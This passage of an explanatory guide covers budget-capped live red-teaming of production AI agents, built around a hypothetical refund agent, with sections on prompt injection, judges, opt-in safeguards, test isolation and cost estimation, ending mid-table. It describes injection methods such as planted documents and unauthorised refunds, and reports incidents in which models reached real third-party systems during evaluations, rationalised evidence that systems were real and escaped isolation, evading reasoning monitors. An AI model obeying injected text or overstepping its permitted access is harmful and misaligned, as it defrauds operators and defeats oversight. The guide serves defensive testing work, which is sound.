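# Budget-capped live red-teaming of production AI systems

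## What live red-teaming is and why it is limited

Live red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it while it runs. A tester sends the system hostile inputs, records what it does and looks for cases where it breaks its own rules. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides red-teaming of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) into two areas. Security red-teaming looks for ways to steal data or trigger forbidden actions. Content red-teaming looks for offensive, unsafe or otherwise unwanted text.

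NVIDIA's account is based on interviews with practitioners, who mostly saw red-teaming as manual and rather playful. Much of it is now automated, with one program writing the attacks, sending them and grading the replies. Unlike a person, the program can run all night without tiring, and every message it sends costs money. Teams therefore commonly make live testing opt-in, so it stays off until someone with authority switches it on, and cap what a run may spend.

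### A refund agent as the example

An online retailer might use a customer-service agent, which is a language model that can act through tools. Tools are functions in the retailer's software that the model can request. This agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, search the company's documents (the returns policy, help articles, staff notes) and issue a refund. Its instructions allow refunds on orders delivered within the last 30 days and require it to refer any refund above $100 to a staff member.

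Refunds are a hard case for AI agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, found that financial fraud was the only customer service category in which agents went along with openly stated malicious goals. This is probably because honest and fraudulent complaints end in the same tool call, so the agent has to check the request against the policy to tell them apart. Outside the laboratory, *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports more than $50,000 in bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, from a few weekends of attacking such systems. One example ends in an unauthorised refund of $4,200.

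A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its training would normally make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Prompt injection gives an agent instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the conversation, from indirect injection, which sits in outside content that the model reads later. A customer who types that the 30-day rule has been lifted for today is attempting direct injection. If someone plants the same sentence in a document that the agent will search, the injection is indirect, and the customer in the chat may be innocent.

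### The path of one probe

A live probe is one hostile test input sent to the running target, with real model calls. The target is the whole system under test, made up of the model and its instructions, filters, data sources and tools. For example, a probe might try to get a refund on an order that arrived 90 days ago.

An attack starts with an attacker model, a language model that writes the hostile message. It receives the goal, a description of the agent and perhaps a record of what has already failed. According to *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), most automatic methods repeat two steps, working out why the last attack failed and then proposing a revised one. Running the attacker model is the first expense. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes, where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.

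The message then reaches the target, where a filter may stop it before the model sees it. Microsoft published a test of an application that answers questions from documents. No attacks succeeded against the version running gpt-4o-mini behind a content filter, which caught many of them. With a small open model instead, 12.5% of the attacks succeeded. Both models are old, but the test shows why a result should be attributed to the whole target rather than to the model alone.

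If the message gets through, the retailer's software adds it to the agent's instructions and sends both to the model. The model may request the order record, then the returns policy, and the software sends each result back as more text to process. One request to the target (a target call) can therefore trigger several paid model calls. In a conversation, the model usually has to process the earlier turns again, so later turns tend to cost more.

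So far the probe has produced only text and usage charges, but the refund tool can do harm. If the model calls the tool and the software carries out the refund, real money leaves the account, unless someone has connected the tool to a test account. Smaller effects, such as a confirmation email to an actual customer or a false entry in the order history, are easier to forget and can also spoil the next test. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated red-teaming tools against ten open-source agent applications, restoring the application from a saved snapshot before every attempt so that one attack could not affect the next.

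The last component is the judge, the program, model or person that decides whether the target failed. A probe that the judge marks as a successful attack is a hit. A judge that is a language model adds a third expense, and it makes mistakes. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes the security firm's attack on a small demonstration chatbot. The automatic grader passed the chatbot on 93% of the tests, but a manual check found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 87%.

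The judge's evidence matters as much as its accuracy. An agent may write "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund, or issue one without mentioning it. Zhou and colleagues accept neither the agent's reply nor the attacking tool's verdict as proof. In their refund scenario, a separate program checks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that authorised no refunds. The retailer's judge should likewise check the payment records before relying on the chat.

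When the judge detects no successful attack, many tools try again. Promptfoo's *Architecture*, which documents a widely used open-source testing tool, describes a loop that ends when the tool finds a vulnerability or reaches its limit on attempts. Testing can therefore end after a few attempts on a weak target, but it runs to the limit on one that resists every attack.

Probe counts and success rates depend on the unit being counted. This report counts a conversation with three exchanges as one probe that uses three target calls, but Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* counts every request as a probe, so the same conversation would count as three. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of all attacks that succeed, which leaves open what counts as one attack. Zhou and colleagues tried four tools, including PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack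 framework. PyRIT succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25%), and those same runs broke 15 of the 46 scenarios at least once (33%). Either percentage could be reported as the ASR, so a report needs to state which unit it uses.

### The same rule in a deterministic test

The retailer can check its 30-day rule without calling a model by using a deterministic test, which fixes both the inputs and the model's replies. A developer writes a model reply once, asking for a refund on the 90-day-old order. The test feeds this reply to the retailer's software and checks that the software refuses the refund. It runs in a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so it can run on every change to the code. Because the same code always gives the same result, a test that used to pass and now fails shows that something in the code changed.

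Such a test treats the model as already compromised and checks whether the code around it still prevents harm. A live probe checks whether anyone can compromise the model with the real filter and documents in place. The result depends on the wording of the prompt, the model version and partly on chance. NVISO points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and that a prompt that has failed several times may work on the next try.

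Which test is more useful to the retailer depends on whether the refund rule is in the agent's instructions or in the code. In NVISO's demonstration, the developer deliberately left permission checks out of the code and relied on the model to follow a short text stating what each user was allowed to do. A refund rule written only in the agent's instructions likewise gives a deterministic test no refusal in the code to check, so only testing a live model can show whether the agent follows the rule. Once the retailer moves the 30-day limit into the refund function, the deterministic test covers most of the financial risk from late refunds. Live probes are still worth running, for instance to find out whether the agent promises refunds it cannot issue.

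### Why teams ration live probes

The obvious reason to limit live red-teaming is money. In the *GreyZone* experiments, the four tools averaged between 12,000 and 19,000 tokens per run, and a test programme consists of many runs. Promptfoo limited users of its free version to 10,000 requests a month because it was paying for the model calls that generate and grade the attacks.

Load on shared services is a less obvious problem and can hurt customers directly. OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute or per day, both for a whole organisation and for each project within it. Some groups of models share one limit, and failed requests count towards it. If the retailer tests from the same project that serves its customers, a burst of probes can cause errors for those customers. Traffic that rises too quickly can also cause errors, even when it stays within the limits. Strands Agents, a toolkit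 for building and testing agents, runs five attacks at a time by default for similar reasons.

Live red-teaming can also have side effects. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents disclosed first to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside party. Those evaluations tested hacking skills with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and testing a refund chat is far less risky. But testers anywhere can wrongly believe that a test is sealed off. For example, a retailer's "test" refund tool might still point at the live payment account.

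Model providers also watch for abuse, and a hostile test can look exactly like it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass its products' guardrails by jailbreaking or prompt injection without prior authorisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an escalation from error messages and a warning email to loss of model access for the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the safeguards on its models with the strongest hacking abilities may occasionally flag legitimate security work. These rules do not ban testing, since OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications. The risk also depends on the test's content. OpenAI aims its safety and cybersecurity checks at dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber activity, so a plea for a late refund is unlikely to trigger them, but a large suite of ready-made attacks covering every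 kind of harm might.

The last reason is that results vary between runs. In one *GreyZone* scenario, each of the four tools tried to make a coding agent disclose credentials, and each succeeded in one or two of its three runs. Such a check is a poor gate for everyday code changes because the same code could pass one run and fail the next, and developers would soon learn to retry until it passed. This is a reason not to wire live probes into every build, but they can still be run often, and if anything the variation calls for more runs.

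### The case against rationing

Attackers target the live system without waiting for its operator to opt in. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are building injection tools aimed at AI agents. Microsoft warns that organisations that deploy agents without testing them against hostile inputs will get their first red-team test from an actual attacker.

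Fixed tests do not fill the gap, because attackers change their approach when something fails. *AutoPI* (2026) cites earlier work on twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some faults also exist only in the deployed system. Beede, in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, spent a month attacking two workplace agents in production and found that they acted with the broad permissions of a service account instead of only those of the person asking. A test with canned replies and stand-in tools could easily miss this fault.

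Infrequent testing also misses rare failures. In *GreyZone*, the attack succeeded in exactly one of twelve runs for four of the 46 scenarios, counting all four tools together. A team that ran one tool once would most likely have missed these failures. The unauthorised-refund attack failed in all twelve runs, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got the $4,200 out of a different system by hand. The two targets are not comparable, but a retailer should hesitate to take comfort from a short automated run that finds nothing.

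These objections make a strong case for testing live, but they mostly don't weaken the practical case for limits. A cap keeps a run from draining the budget or crowding out customers, and using a non-production copy of the system prevents real refunds. The objections do rule out leaving live tests off permanently. Microsoft recommends scheduled runs both before and after deployment, and a schedule is probably the simplest way to ensure that tests that are off by default still get run.

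The work then goes in this order:

1. Get permission for the run and settle exactly which system it may attack.
2. Estimate what it will cost.
3. Set the caps and make sure they really stop the run.
4. Divide the budget among the attacks.
5. Confirm any hits and read them beside the deterministic tests.
6. If there were no hits, work out how much that is worth.
7. Compare the run with earlier ones and decide on the release, with a note of what remains untested.

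## Who may switch on a live run, and against what

Developers at the retailer may run their tests dozens of times a day, and none of those runs should attack the refund agent by accident. Teams usually prevent this with several safeguards. The test program skips live tests unless someone explicitly turns them on, and a live run needs its own key to the model provider, with its own spending limit. The target has to be on a list of permitted targets, and a named person has to approve the run. No single safeguard is very reliable, so it helps that they tend to fail for different reasons.

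### The locks and how they fail

Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for building agents, blocks requests to real models when a developer sets ALLOW_MODEL_REQUESTS to False. Pydantic's *Testing* recommends doing this for the whole test suite and using a stand-in model, which either calls every tool with made-up values or follows a short function that the developer writes. If the developer forgets the stand-in, the test then raises an error instead of making a paid request. A copy of the toolkit's code on Glama, a software directory, shows that its own developers do the same.

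This setting only covers requests that go through the toolkit in the test program. If the retailer's attack tool is a separate program that sends messages to the agent over the network, the setting won't stop it, and the agent will call its model as usual.

Pydantic AI's live tests are unlikely to run by mistake. In the copy on Glama, the test program skips the whole file unless an environment variable (a named setting that programs read from their machine) has the exact value "CHARGE-ME!". The programmer Simon Willison uses a command-line flag instead. His tests create and destroy real cloud resources only when he adds that flag to the test command, as he explains in Datasette's *Opt-in integration tests with pytest --integration*.

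A flag lasts for one command, but an environment variable can apply to every job on a shared build server, which runs everyone's tests after each code change. Someone who sets the variable there to get one live test working has switched on live tests for everybody, and the next routine change to the website may trigger an attack on the refund agent. The agent framework PraisonAI documents a safer set-up, in which a person starts the job by hand, and the switch and the model keys exist only during the step that runs the live tests.

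A single switch is also not enough when some tests can do lasting harm. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has a general switch for live tests and further switches for particular suites. Its phone-call test does a dry run unless the tester adds a confirmation. The developer narumiruna, who maintains a trading library, has put off writing tests that place orders or withdraw money, and plans a separate switch for them. The retailer could likewise use one switch for attacks on a simulated refund tool and another for any probe that could move money.

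A dedicated key limits the damage when someone leaves the live-run switch on, because a job without the key can't make paid model calls. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, documents its evaluation platform in *Testing*. METR's build server tests code changes proposed by outside contributors with a stand-in model and no secret keys. It tests METR's own branches with a real model and a real key.

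People tend to undo this lock for convenience. In one small project, Francis Secada replaced a list of named secrets with a script that passes every stored secret to the build job, so that nobody has to update the list. If he added a key for live tests, ordinary jobs would get it too. Tests can also pick up keys from a developer's own machine. By default, OpenClaw's live tests fall back on keys they find in the environment, so a test could easily run up charges on a key meant for something else.

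Teams usually list permitted targets in a configuration file, as in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. A list of friendly names is weak protection, because a name like "refund-test" may lead to the live system. It is safer to list full addresses and account numbers and have the program check them before the first probe. Even then, two settings can fail to match. In METR's instructions, a script looks up the address of the chosen deployment, but the tester logs in separately and has to pick the same one.

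The available controls may also be too coarse to enforce a list of permitted destinations. According to agent-exam's *Evals that touch the network*, a tester using OpenAI's Codex command-line agent can turn on network access only for all approved commands, not for a single one. Any such list then has to be enforced somewhere else, such as in a firewall.

The last safeguard is a person's approval. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) leaves the decision to management, based on a proposal that covers the purpose, target, schedule, estimated cost and team. But the run can change after the manager has approved it. Promptfoo's standard run command writes new attacks and sends them in one step, so someone who approved the configuration hasn't seen the attacks. Using separate commands to write and send them lets the approver read them first. Attacks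 that adapt to the agent's replies don't exist until the run is under way, so the approver can only agree to their goals, tools and limits. Promptfoo can also label each run with its build number and code version, which lets someone check afterwards that the run matched the approval.

### Four places to run the attack

The approver also has to decide where the attack will take place. The retailer has four options:

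| Place | What it can miss | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Real model with simulated tools | Faults in the real tools, permissions and payment code | Model charges and the provider's abuse checks |
| Staging copy (a private duplicate of the live system) | Anything that differs from production, such as data, filters or permissions | A forgotten connection to a live service |
| Production with test accounts | Faults that depend on a real customer's history or a staff member's access | Load on the live service, false alarms, false records |
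| Production with ordinary permissions | Only what the probes don't try | Real refunds, exposed customer data, messages to customers |

*AI security testing*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. It also recommends sending attacks through the system's normal interface, so that they meet the same filters as a customer's message.

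Simulated tools fall short of that standard, but they are a sensible place to start. To find out whether a customer can talk the agent into requesting a late refund, the retailer needs the real model, instructions and filters, but not a refund tool that pays out. The deterministic test covers whether the refund code would carry out the request, and OWASP also recommends checking tool calls separately from the model. The main danger is that simulated tools may be unrealistic. If the simulated order search always returns a complete record, for example, it won't show what the agent does when the delivery date is missing.

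The staging copy is the natural place to test indirect injection, where a planted document may mislead the agent, because in production a customer's question might retrieve that document. OWASP recommends adding the document through the system's normal import process and confirming that a search returns it before the test. Otherwise the agent may appear to resist an attack that it never received.

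The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that staging results may differ from production results. For an agent with tools, I expect permissions to be a common cause of the difference.

 

A staging copy with a new, tidy service account could easily hide the broad permissions that Beede found in production.

The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that testing a production system can slow the service for customers and trigger the system's defences. If the system learns from its conversations, hostile test messages can also change its later behaviour, so the team should find out beforehand whether it can undo the change.

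Test accounts only partly reduce these risks. An invented customer can't lose real money, but testing whether the agent will open another customer's order can expose a real person's data if the attack works. The retailer should therefore try attacks across accounts in staging first. Routine probing of a refund tool is hard to justify in production with ordinary permissions. A few supervised probes there make more sense when the team suspects a fault that staging can't reproduce, with refunds kept small and reversible by staff.

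### Isolation after the 2026 test incidents

All of this assumes that a test environment is as sealed as its owners think. In the Anthropic incidents it was not, because a configuration error had left an internet connection open.

In its September assessment, Anthropic traces the four incidents to seven test runs. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access but didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, reports that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only after finding records that its first search had missed.

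Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Testers therefore can't count on a model to notice the mistake and stop. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for two newer models was about 30%, which is still too high to rely on them instead of closing the connection.

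The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. They began on 25 July 2026. The test had no monitoring of its own, but the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Internet access used to be the default in these tests, but the institute now requires a reason for granting it.

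Even a correctly configured barrier can fail. Anthropic's July account notes that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

In August Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and set out rules for outside partners who test its models with reduced safeguards. By default the test environment may connect only to the model provider, and the partner must check this before every evaluation. Keys stay outside the environment. The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because such claims may be false. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes out of scope.

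The monitor should check the model's actions as well as its explanations. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the incident records, those that reviewed the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The retailer can guard against the same configuration error by having the test program try to connect to the live payment service before each run, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. An attacker model that only writes text, which an ordinary program then delivers to one fixed address, cannot reach any other system. A model with its own browser or command line might, so it needs the full set of precautions.

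### What the permission should cover

Owning the agent doesn't give the retailer the right to attack everything connected to it. OpenAI's *Red teaming* restricts the company's testing service to code and other assets that the customer owns or has express authorisation to test. The payment processor, the courier's tracking service and the helpdesk software probably belong to other companies, so the retailer needs those companies' written permission or has to use simulations instead. If it hires outside testers, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests a contract that covers confidential information, forbids subcontracting and states who is liable if something breaks.

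The model provider's terms also apply, so the retailer should check them for request limits as well as rules on jailbreaking. The institute advises against flooding a commercial service with requests, and against single requests designed to use up its resources.

Operations staff need to know what the test involves, when it will run and what it might affect. Attack traffic can fill the security logs, and the institute suggests asking staff to suppress some alerts during the test. But staff might then miss a real attack during the same hours, and the team can't learn whether they would have noticed the test attack, which the institute wants in the final report. A reasonable compromise is to leave the alerts on, label the test traffic and tell whoever is on duty how to recognise it. If the team relaxes a filter, it should record the change, because it is then testing a different target from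 the one customers use.

The test data should consist of invented customers and orders, with email addresses that the retailer controls so that confirmations don't reach strangers. Putting a unique random string in each record helps reveal leaks. If a string from one customer's record appears in another customer's chat, the agent has disclosed something it shouldn't have. OpenClaw's tests use such strings to prove that an agent has read a file.

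Logs need to be complete, because the team will use them to repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They are also sensitive, since they contain working attacks and perhaps customer data. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends protected storage for a fixed period. METR's build logs are public, so they show only the outcome of a failed test, a short reason with passwords and keys masked, and reference numbers that staff can look up elsewhere.

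Before the run starts, the team should agree on what would make it stop, who can stop it and how to repair any damage. Stopping the run must also keep waiting jobs from starting. Revoking the dedicated key is a crude backup that works even if the test program has frozen, but it only cuts off the components that use that key. The refund agent may use a different key, so the team also needs a way to disable the refund tool.

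Clean-up means deleting the test accounts and restoring any defences that the team relaxed. After its incident, the UK institute also worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the models had left behind. Leftovers can also spoil later results. In that incident, some models found and used accounts that an earlier run had created. In the retailer's case, a planted document is the easiest thing to overlook. OWASP warns that deleting the original may leave copies in the search index or in stored search results, so the team should search for the document after deleting it.

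### When nobody opts in

These restrictions may lead people to stop running live tests, and tests that rarely run tend to stop working. Pydantic AI's live test file covers eight model providers, but its developers have disabled the tests for three of them. They noted that one service seemed unreliable, one test had started failing and another might be causing the build server to hang. Tests for Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for AI applications, broke without anyone noticing because the routine checks on code changes didn't run them, according to a March 2025 fix in a copy of the project's history hosted by Kvant. According to another entry on Kvant, the test program skips the relevant tests if the user doesn't name a model.

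A person should approve a series of runs in advance and let a scheduler start them. The approval can name the target, the types of attack, the key, the permitted hours and an expiry date, and any change to these should require a new approval. This keeps a person in charge without requiring anyone to remember each run.

The schedule also needs an alarm for missed runs. METR runs its live checks once a day and after every successful deployment of its main code to a test system. These checks confirm that the platform works and don't attack anything, but the scheduling problem is the same. A skipped test counts as a failure, and a failure sends a message to the team's chat channel, so anyone who adds a test that can't run on that system has to exclude it explicitly.

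METR's arrangement still has a gap. If the protected settings for the run are missing or incomplete, the build server skips the whole job, marks it green and sends no message. That is reasonable before setup is finished, but the same thing would happen if a setting were later deleted. The retailer can close this gap with a separate program that raises an alarm if there is no record of a finished run by the expected date. The program should also check the number of probes sent, since a run that sent none would otherwise pass as clean.

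## Estimating what a run will cost

The safer way to estimate the cost of a run is to estimate how many requests it will send to the target, then price everything each request triggers. Multiplying the number of tests by a price per test can be wrong by a factor of four, because one test may send many requests.

### The cost formula

The numbers of goals, variants, repeats and turns determine how many target calls a run makes. Goals are what the attacker tries to achieve, such as a refund on a 90-day-old order. Variants are different ways of attempting each goal, repeats are how many times the team tries each variant, and turns are the messages the attacker sends in each conversation.

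*target calls = goals × variants × repeats × turns*

If the retailer chooses 12 goals, 5 variants and 3 repeats, the run will have 180 probes. At an average of four turns per probe, that is 720 target calls.

The next step is to price the calls. Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents waste computing time, therefore multiplies each call's input and output tokens by separate prices and adds up the results. The full formula for a live run has a few more terms:

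*cost = target calls × (target + attacker model + paid tools) + judge calls × judge + retries + preparation*

The table below applies it to the refund agent, using invented but plausible token counts and prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The judge reads each conversation once, at the end.

| Component | Calls | Tokens per call (in / out) | Cost per call | Total |
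|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 720 | 9,000 / 600 | $0.024 | $17.28 |
| Attacker model | 720 | 2,500 / 300 | $0.008 | $5.76 |
| Judge | 180 | 6,000 / 200 | $0.014 | $2.52 |
| Courier's tracking service | 720 | none | $0.005 | $3.60 |
| Total | | | | $29.16 |

If 5% of the calls fail for technical reasons and have to run again at full price, the total rises to about $31. A new attempt by the attacker counts as a target call, not a retry.

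The cost of a conversation rises faster than the number of turns, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn. Suppose the agent's instructions and the first message take up 2,000 tokens, and each later turn adds 1,000. The model then reads 14,000 tokens over four turns but 44,000 over eight. Some providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the increase.

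Tool charges vary even more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost study of security agents, paid half a cent for a web search but $1.29 for a website's registration history. The study counted the full price even when it reused a saved copy, so that its figures would reflect normal use. It left out the cost of servers, storage and analysts' time. For the retailer's $31 run, paying someone to read the conversations would probably cost more than the models.

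Preparation covers writing the attacks before any of them reach the target. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on personal assistants, reports that its own tool needed about 22 model calls to generate one scenario, while two other tools needed 55 and 103. These counts exclude running the scenario against the target and judging the outcome, so a budget based on them alone would be far too small. A team that saves and reuses its attacks pays for most of the preparation only once.

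### Netguru's test of its sales agent

The best-documented commercial example is *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* by Netguru, a software consultancy that used Promptfoo to test Omega, its own AI sales agent. Promptfoo organises tests into plugins, each of which generates one kind of attack, such as attempts to see another customer's data. Netguru priced sets of plugins that match published security and compliance frameworks.

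The set for the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has 19 plugins and came to 7,980 probes. Netguru follows Promptfoo in counting each call to the target as one probe. At about 5,000 tokens per probe, the run needs 39.9 million tokens, or about $400 at $10 per million. A reduced version, with five tests per plugin and fewer attack strategies, came to 1,615 probes and about $80, and cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 21 minutes. The largest set had 59 plugins and 24,780 probes, for about $1,239.

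These figures are a consultancy's estimates, not actual bills. All nine full-size sets have exactly 420 probes per plugin and run at about 80 probes a minute, so the counts and times probably came from a calculation. Promptfoo's setup screens can produce such numbers before a run starts. A code change by will-holley (2025), *feat(webui): add estimated probes display to red team review page*, puts the estimated probe count directly below the estimated duration.

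The price per probe is also rough. Netguru applies one price to all tokens, although agents usually read far more than they write. If 4,500 of the 5,000 tokens were input, the $400 run would cost about $112 at the prices in the refund example. But the estimate probably leaves out what Omega's real tools would charge, because Netguru's published commands appear to switch on simulated services. I trust the comparison between the two runs more than either dollar figure.

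The reduced run costs a fifth as much, but Netguru warns that it may explore some kinds of weakness only partly and require more manual review. Fewer probes also make a clean result less convincing.

### Why test counts mislead

A Promptfoo example file, in a copy hosted by DagsHub, gives a simple formula for the number of tests:

*tests per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies) × languages*

A strategy is a way of delivering an attack, such as rewording it or putting it in code. Netguru's reduced run used five tests per plugin, three strategies and, judging by its settings, one language. The formula gives 5 × (1 + 3), or 20 tests per plugin, but Netguru's 1,615 probes across 19 plugins average 85 per plugin, more than four times as many.

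Most of the gap comes from strategies that send several requests for each test. The "basic" strategy sends the original attack once. The "meta" strategy makes up to 10 attempts by default, according to Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy*, and the "composite" strategy generates five variations, according to Promptfoo's *Composite Jailbreaks Strategy*. Together, the three strategies send up to 16 requests per test, or 80 per plugin. The estimate of 85 probably counts the original attack twice, once as the test itself and once as the basic strategy.

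At Netguru's price of five cents per probe, the simple formula would estimate the reduced run at $19 instead of $80. The error can get much larger. Increasing the meta strategy's limit from 10 attempts to 50, as in one of Promptfoo's sample configurations, raises the maximum from 80 requests per plugin to 280 without adding any tests.

Promptfoo also generates a separate set of tests for each combination of language and context. A context is a situation such as being logged in as a customer or an administrator. Three languages and two contexts would multiply the retailer's bill by about six.

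These totals are closer to maximums than predictions, because the meta strategy stops early when an attack succeeds. If the retailer fixes its agent and repeats the same run, the second bill could therefore be higher.

### Which component costs most

Published cost breakdowns differ, mainly because teams use their models differently. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) estimates an average of $0.067 per attack on six commercial and open models, including $0.046 for the target and $0.020 for the attacker model. The target therefore accounts for 69% of the estimate, but the table omits the three models that judged the replies, so the target's true share was smaller.

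The average also reflects how easily the attacks on those targets succeeded. By the looser of the study's two definitions of success, 41 of the 42 attacks worked, half of them within two turns. The one failure ran to the limit of 15 turns, about five times the average number of turns. If attacks on a refund agent ran that long, each would probably cost at least 33 cents.

Judging was the largest expense in *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026). It accounted for $22.01 of the $41.07 spent on the first run (54%) and $54.04 of the $74.78 spent on the second (72%). The target accounted for 45% and 24%, and the attacker model for less than 4% each time. The judges cost less per token than the targets, but three of them read every attack and reply in full, so together they processed four to six times as many tokens.

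The cost per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of finding a fault. In the second run, which faced better-defended models, the cost per attempt fell from about 3 cents to 1.5 cents, partly because refusals are shorter than full answers. But the cost per successful attack rose from 7 cents to 29 cents, because far fewer attempts worked.

These shares are approximate. Gautam and colleagues counted every four characters of saved text as one token and used another model's price for two models with no public price. They also left out the coding agent that directed the attacks. Counting saved text can miss the reasoning that some models generate before they answer, which providers usually bill as output. In a Promptfoo test that Willison ran in April 2025, reasoning made up 72% of the output tokens from the models under test (38,272 of 53,183), and an estimate based on the visible answers would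 have missed it.

The attacker model can also account for most of the cost. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) put the attacker's cost at about $115 and the target's at about $20 while its tool was learning which attacks worked. The researchers paid about $20 out of pocket because a subscription covered the attacker. A retailer paying by the token would pay for both.

Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes scripted attacks that need no attacker model. Teams that run models on rented hardware need to estimate costs differently. One five-day search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for graphics processors and only about $10 for calls to a commercial model.

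In the refund example, the judge costs $2.52. If the retailer had three judges check every turn at the same price, judging would cost $30.24, more than half of the new total of about $57. The retailer should check how often its judges run before looking for a cheaper attacker model. In Promptfoo, one setting controls both the models that write the attacks and those that grade the replies, so switching to a cheaper attacker can also weaken the judge.

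### Measuring the cost with a pilot

A pilot is a small run that replaces the guesses in the formula with measurements. About 20 to 50 probes is a reasonable size, though this is a rule of thumb rather than an established standard. Since a pilot sends real attacks, it needs the same permission as a full run.

The probes should be a random sample of the planned run that includes every major type of attack. The first 30 on the list might all be short, single-message attacks. The target, attacker model, judge and their settings should be the same as in the full run.

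The team then records the calls, input tokens, output tokens and tool charges for each component. *Proteus* (2026), a study of attacks on add-ons for AI agents, sent its attacker, target and judging calls through one gateway that logged their cost. The retailer could do the same if the refund agent's own model calls also pass through the gateway. Otherwise the log would leave out the largest cost in the example.

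Suppose 30 pilot probes cost an average of $0.21 each, compared with the $0.16 that the table implies. The full run of 180 probes would cost about $38. The uncertainty in the average is roughly the standard deviation (how widely the costs vary) divided by the square root of the number of pilot probes. If the standard deviation is $0.20, the uncertainty is just under 4 cents per probe. Allowing twice that in either direction gives a range of about $25 to $51 for the full run, so it would be sensible to ask for $50 rather than $38.

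The team also needs a high percentile, such as the cost that 95% of probes stay below, because an average can hide a few very expensive cases. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which tested how well AI agents find flaws in Android apps, one agent's average cost on each app ranged from $5.68 to $65.80 across one set of nine apps, with a mean of about $27. A pilot on the cheapest app alone would have given an estimate of about a fifth of that mean.

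Small pilots can easily miss such extremes. The chance that 20 random probes include none from the costliest 5% is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 50 probes, it falls to about 8%. If the retailer can afford only 20, it should assume that later probes may cost more than the most expensive one in the pilot. The high percentile is also a useful starting point for a limit that stops a runaway probe.

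Attacks that learn as they go can use more tokens per attempt as a run continues. *AutoPI* measured the attack tool from *Agent Against Agent* and found that its attempts grew from 2,500 generated tokens to an average of 11,500. A pilot that stopped after the first few attempts would have greatly underestimated the cost, so at least some pilot probes need to run to their full planned length.

Errors can also distort the average. In Willison's test, 50 of the 175 results were errors because he had given a key the wrong name. Failed calls like these may cost almost nothing, so including them would make the estimate for the full run too low. The team should fix the fault and repeat those probes before calculating the average.

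### Why old estimates expire

An estimate depends on prices at the time it is made. Providers can change what they charge, and a newer model may do the same work for less. For example, if a run is estimated at $400 and six months later a new model can do the job at half the price, the run would then cost $200.

The retailer can't simply halve its old figure, because it gets that saving only by changing models. The target has to keep using the model that serves customers, so its cost falls only if the provider cuts that model's price or the retailer replaces it. The retailer can switch the attacker and judge models more freely, although a new judge may grade differently.

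Token counts can move the other way, because a new model may reason for longer and a new tool may add thousands of tokens to every request. An estimate should therefore list calls and tokens separately from prices, and record the model versions and the date of the price list. *OTora* fixed its prices as of 1 October 2025 for this reason. If only the prices change, the retailer can recalculate the total in minutes, but a change to the agent's model, instructions or tools requires a new pilot, which would cost about $6 in this example.

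## Setting and enforcing the caps

The retailer's pilot suggested a budget of about $50, but approving that amount doesn't stop the test program from spending $80. Enforcing the budget requires a cap, a software limit that ends a probe or the whole run. Most teams need several caps because each kind measures only one thing.

### What each cap controls

| Cap | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
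| Output tokens per call | A single very long reply | Input tokens and the number of calls |
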